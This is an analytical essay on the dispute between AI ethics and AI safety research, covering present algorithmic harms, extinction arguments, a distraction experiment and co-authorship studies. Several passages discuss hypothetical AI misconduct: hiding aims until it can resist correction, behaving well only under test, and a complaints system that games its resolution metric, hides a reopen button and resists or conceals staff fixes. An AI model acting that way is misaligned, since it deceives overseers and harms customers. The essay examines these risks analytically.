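Some harms from algorithms have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. Police arrested Robert Williams after a false face match, and the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from people under its Robodebt scheme. In a 2016 New York Times article, the researcher Kate Crawford pointed to racial bias in criminal risk scores. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes her calling fear of superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

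Researchers on present harms can also check whether their remedies work. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could measure how much a new prediction target reduced the hospital algorithm's bias. Nobody can do this for a system that doesn't exist yet. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American in 2023, complained that too many publications about AI come from company laboratories or industry-funded groups, and that many of their results can't be reproduced.

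The dispute is also about power. Welfare claimants and criminal defendants have few ways to get a government's attention, and they may lose what little they get if officials focus on vivid warnings of extinction. Some critics cited by Bristow and colleagues add that the wealthy worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. Critics also suspect that the warnings benefit AI companies, since they make the companies' products sound impressively powerful, and rules for future systems cost less than rules for those already on sale. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative risks.

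On this view, when money and attention are limited, documented suffering should come before a danger whose probability nobody can measure, even if that danger is real.

### The case for early work on severe risks

Häggström (2024) makes the opposing case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that people can build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities needed to take control of the world, that they may do so fairly soon, and that the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare unless people take great care.

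Häggström supports the first claim by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. The third claim rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable system would not automatically care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly any final goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. It would also benefit from hiding its aims until it was strong enough to resist correction.

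That last possibility is the main reason to start early. A developer who waits for clear evidence of danger may be testing a system that can recognise the test and behave well during it. Häggström accepts that none of this is proven, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore. The concern extends beyond philosophers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

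The moral argument starts from equality. If all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born, then a catastrophe that ended humanity would be worse than almost anything else. Baum notes the irony that the same principle motivates opposition to racial bias. Even counting only the about eight billion people alive today, work that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But if the true reduction were one in a billion, the same work would save eight lives on average, and no experiment can tell the two apart. The size of the reduction is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

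### What "near-term" leaves unclear

People often describe this as a dispute between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone object that these labels conflate how advanced the AI systems are with how soon their effects arrive. The invented examples below separate the two.

| | Effects within months | Effects over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems | A lender wrongly refuses Dana a loan | Biased lending leaves her neighbourhood permanently poorer |
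| Much more advanced systems | A company replaces most of its office staff | Governments that rely on AI lose the ability to overrule it |

Researchers on current harms and researchers on severe risks can both easily neglect the lasting effects of present systems. The first group tends to study immediate decisions, such as a refusal, and the second tends to study systems that don't exist yet. Besides lasting inequality, Prunkl and Whittlestone mention gradual changes in what people expect to keep private.

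They add that the labels can lead researchers to misunderstand each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. The two actually disagreed about whether work done now could reduce the danger. The label "long-term" has also become confusing. Häggström notes that experts' estimates of when transformative AI would arrive were typically measured in decades in 2020, but had often fallen below ten years by 2024.

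Clearer terms remove some misunderstandings but do not settle the dispute. Bristow and colleagues find that the camps still disagree on how likely uncontrollable AI is, and on whether to prioritize the total number of people at risk or those who are already worst off.

Baum had proposed a reconciliation before Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote. He suggested replacing the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for the benefit of society. Members of the second group could work together to change the norms of computer science, find techniques that make any AI system more beneficial, and promote policies that cover present and future systems. Baum thought they would often do best to emphasise present systems, because officials and most AI researchers already cared about those. His proposal works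 well for projects that both camps want, but it gives little guidance to a foundation that must choose between funding an audit of welfare software and a study of deception by advanced models.

### Testing the claim of distraction

Attention to extinction can reduce or increase attention to present harms, depending on how it changes the total attention paid to the dangers of AI. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about these dangers, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. If the number on extinction rises to 50 and the total stays the same, the number on present harms falls to 50. If alarm about extinction also raises the total to 150, the number on present harms rises to 100. Häggström describes both possibilities and concludes that deciding between them requires evidence.

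Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on individual readers in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

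The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
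| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible without consistently reducing concern about immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger repeat didn't confirm it. Its reported figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall that large is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

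Reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, though. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a minister drafting a bill or a foundation dividing a budget has to choose between them. The researchers also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article discusses only the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

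### Money, policy and the UK institute

There is little evidence that money or official attention moved away from present harms in 2023. In August, a few months after the open letters, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

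The UK's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that international meetings suit global dangers and that countries could deal with bias through existing processes.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument "largely unsupported". Häggström reached a similar view, but both rely partly on the same 2023 data, so they don't provide independent confirmation. Interest in AI as a whole had also jumped after the release of ChatGPT, and comparing one year with the next can't rule out that present harms would have gained even more attention if nobody had talked about extinction.

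Some people see the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a sign that present harms can lose government attention. When the UK founded the institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", Fortune (2025) reported, while the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start.

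Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that a government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, another research group, saw the agency's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI.

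The change shows that a public body can drop bias from its work, but it is weak evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. Kyle presented it as part of a plan to use AI for economic growth, and two of the institute's priorities, fraud and child sexual abuse, are present harms. The institute also dropped the word "safety" from its name, which makes the change hard to read as a victory for AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting rules that would reduce the harm their products already do.

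### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its share of safety terms and each author by the scores of their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If people from two camps of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

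The method produces some of this separation. An author's label comes from the papers that author wrote, including the co-written papers that link authors in the network. Two people who have only written together must therefore get the same label, however broad their interests. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity and so can't correct for it.

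It is also unclear how they counted authors with mixed scores, who make up 51% of the 4,564. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field. Yet by their definitions a safety-only author could never write with an ethics-only author, because the joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed score. The other 16.9% of links must therefore involve mixed authors whom they assigned to a camp, and a different assignment rule could change the result.

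Keywords can also put papers in the wrong camp. The keyword list treats "explainability" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term, so a paper about explaining a loan refusal to an applicant could count as either, depending on its wording. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly matched 41.3% of papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed with those of human checkers more than 90% of the time, but the keywords still determined the camp of each remaining paper.

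The divide looks smaller by another of their measures, the share of researcher pairs connected by five or fewer co-authorship links. That share is 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% expected by chance, but it is only 15.0% for pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both as disengaged.

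That cutoff matters because a paper that mentions the other field only in passing scores 2 for engagement and usually counts as disengaged. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field at all. Counting every mention as engagement would reduce the disengaged share to about two-thirds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores don't measure intention. A researcher studying bias in a chest X-ray model may have no reason to discuss existential risk.

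The model's scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, but by then their judgements were no longer independent of the model's. If 2% of the papers the model classed as disengaged were actually engaged, the headline figure would fall only from 95.4% to about 93.5%, but the number of engaged papers would rise from 163 to about 230. Comparisons among the engaged papers are therefore much less reliable than the overall result.

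One such comparison supports Häggström's impression that most demands that the other side be quiet come from AI ethics. The model classified 26 ethics papers and six safety papers as rejecting the other field's approach outright. In the whole collection, 59 papers tried to build a shared approach, often by using a safety technique to address an ethical question such as whose values a model should follow.

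The two fields share more problems than these numbers suggest. Both study how to explain a model's output, whether standard tests measure what they are meant to, and who should oversee developers. Both also need to know when one safeguard undermines another. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech can make a language model more biased against marginalised groups.

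### Optimising the wrong measure

Both kinds of failure can occur when a system optimises a measurable stand-in for what people want. The hospital algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, but the hospital wanted to find the patients who needed care most. Safety researchers fear that the same mistake could become more dangerous as systems gain more ways to act.

Suppose a company wants its customers' problems solved, but it gives an AI system 100 complaints a week and scores it by how many it marks as resolved.

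| What the system does | Marked as resolved | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each customer | 60 | 55 |
| Also closes any case after a day without a reply | 85 | 50 |
| Also hides the button for reopening a case | 98 | 40 |

A system that can only write answers scores 60. If it can also close cases, training that rewards the score will favour closing them early. If it can edit the company's website, hiding the button raises the score to 98 while the number of solved problems falls to 40. The objective stays the same, but the system can take more actions. If staff put the button back, the score would drop to 85, so a system that planned ahead would have a reason to stop them or conceal what it had done. Häggström's argument about instrumental goals applies the same logic to systems that could resist a whole society.

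The hospital algorithm had no such options. It calculated scores, people decided how to use them, and its developers could choose a new target without the model resisting. A better target might not be enough for a system that could resist the change. The hospital case therefore shows that a poor stand-in can hurt people, but it provides little evidence about whether a future system would seek power. That depends on how systems that plan and act behave when someone tries to correct them.

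Many present harms also have causes that a better objective wouldn't remove. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for older injustices in the institutions around a system and ask whose interests the objective serves. In the Dutch benefits affair, even a perfect fraud score would have left the harsh repayment rules in place.

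### A position between the camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending existing institutions against AI. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. Narayanan and Kapoor developed part of this view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

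Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An optimist may predict that superintelligent AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle, but want to find out whether trials could be sped up without making them less safe. They accuse many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, of treating AI's capabilities as the only thing that matters. They also criticise people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, for instance by resisting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

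They treat alignment, making a system's goals match what people want, as only one of several defences. They think the most neglected defence is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for this regularly. They report in their first results that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

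Much of this agenda would help with both present and future harms. A welfare office that can quickly reverse a wrong decision is better protected against both a biased model and a more capable system that makes subtler mistakes. But Kapoor and colleagues assume that institutions will keep limiting what AI can do. If Häggström is right that a system could deceive its overseers and outmanoeuvre them, those limits might fail when people most needed them. Someone who thinks this likely will still want more work on alignment than Kapoor and colleagues recommend.
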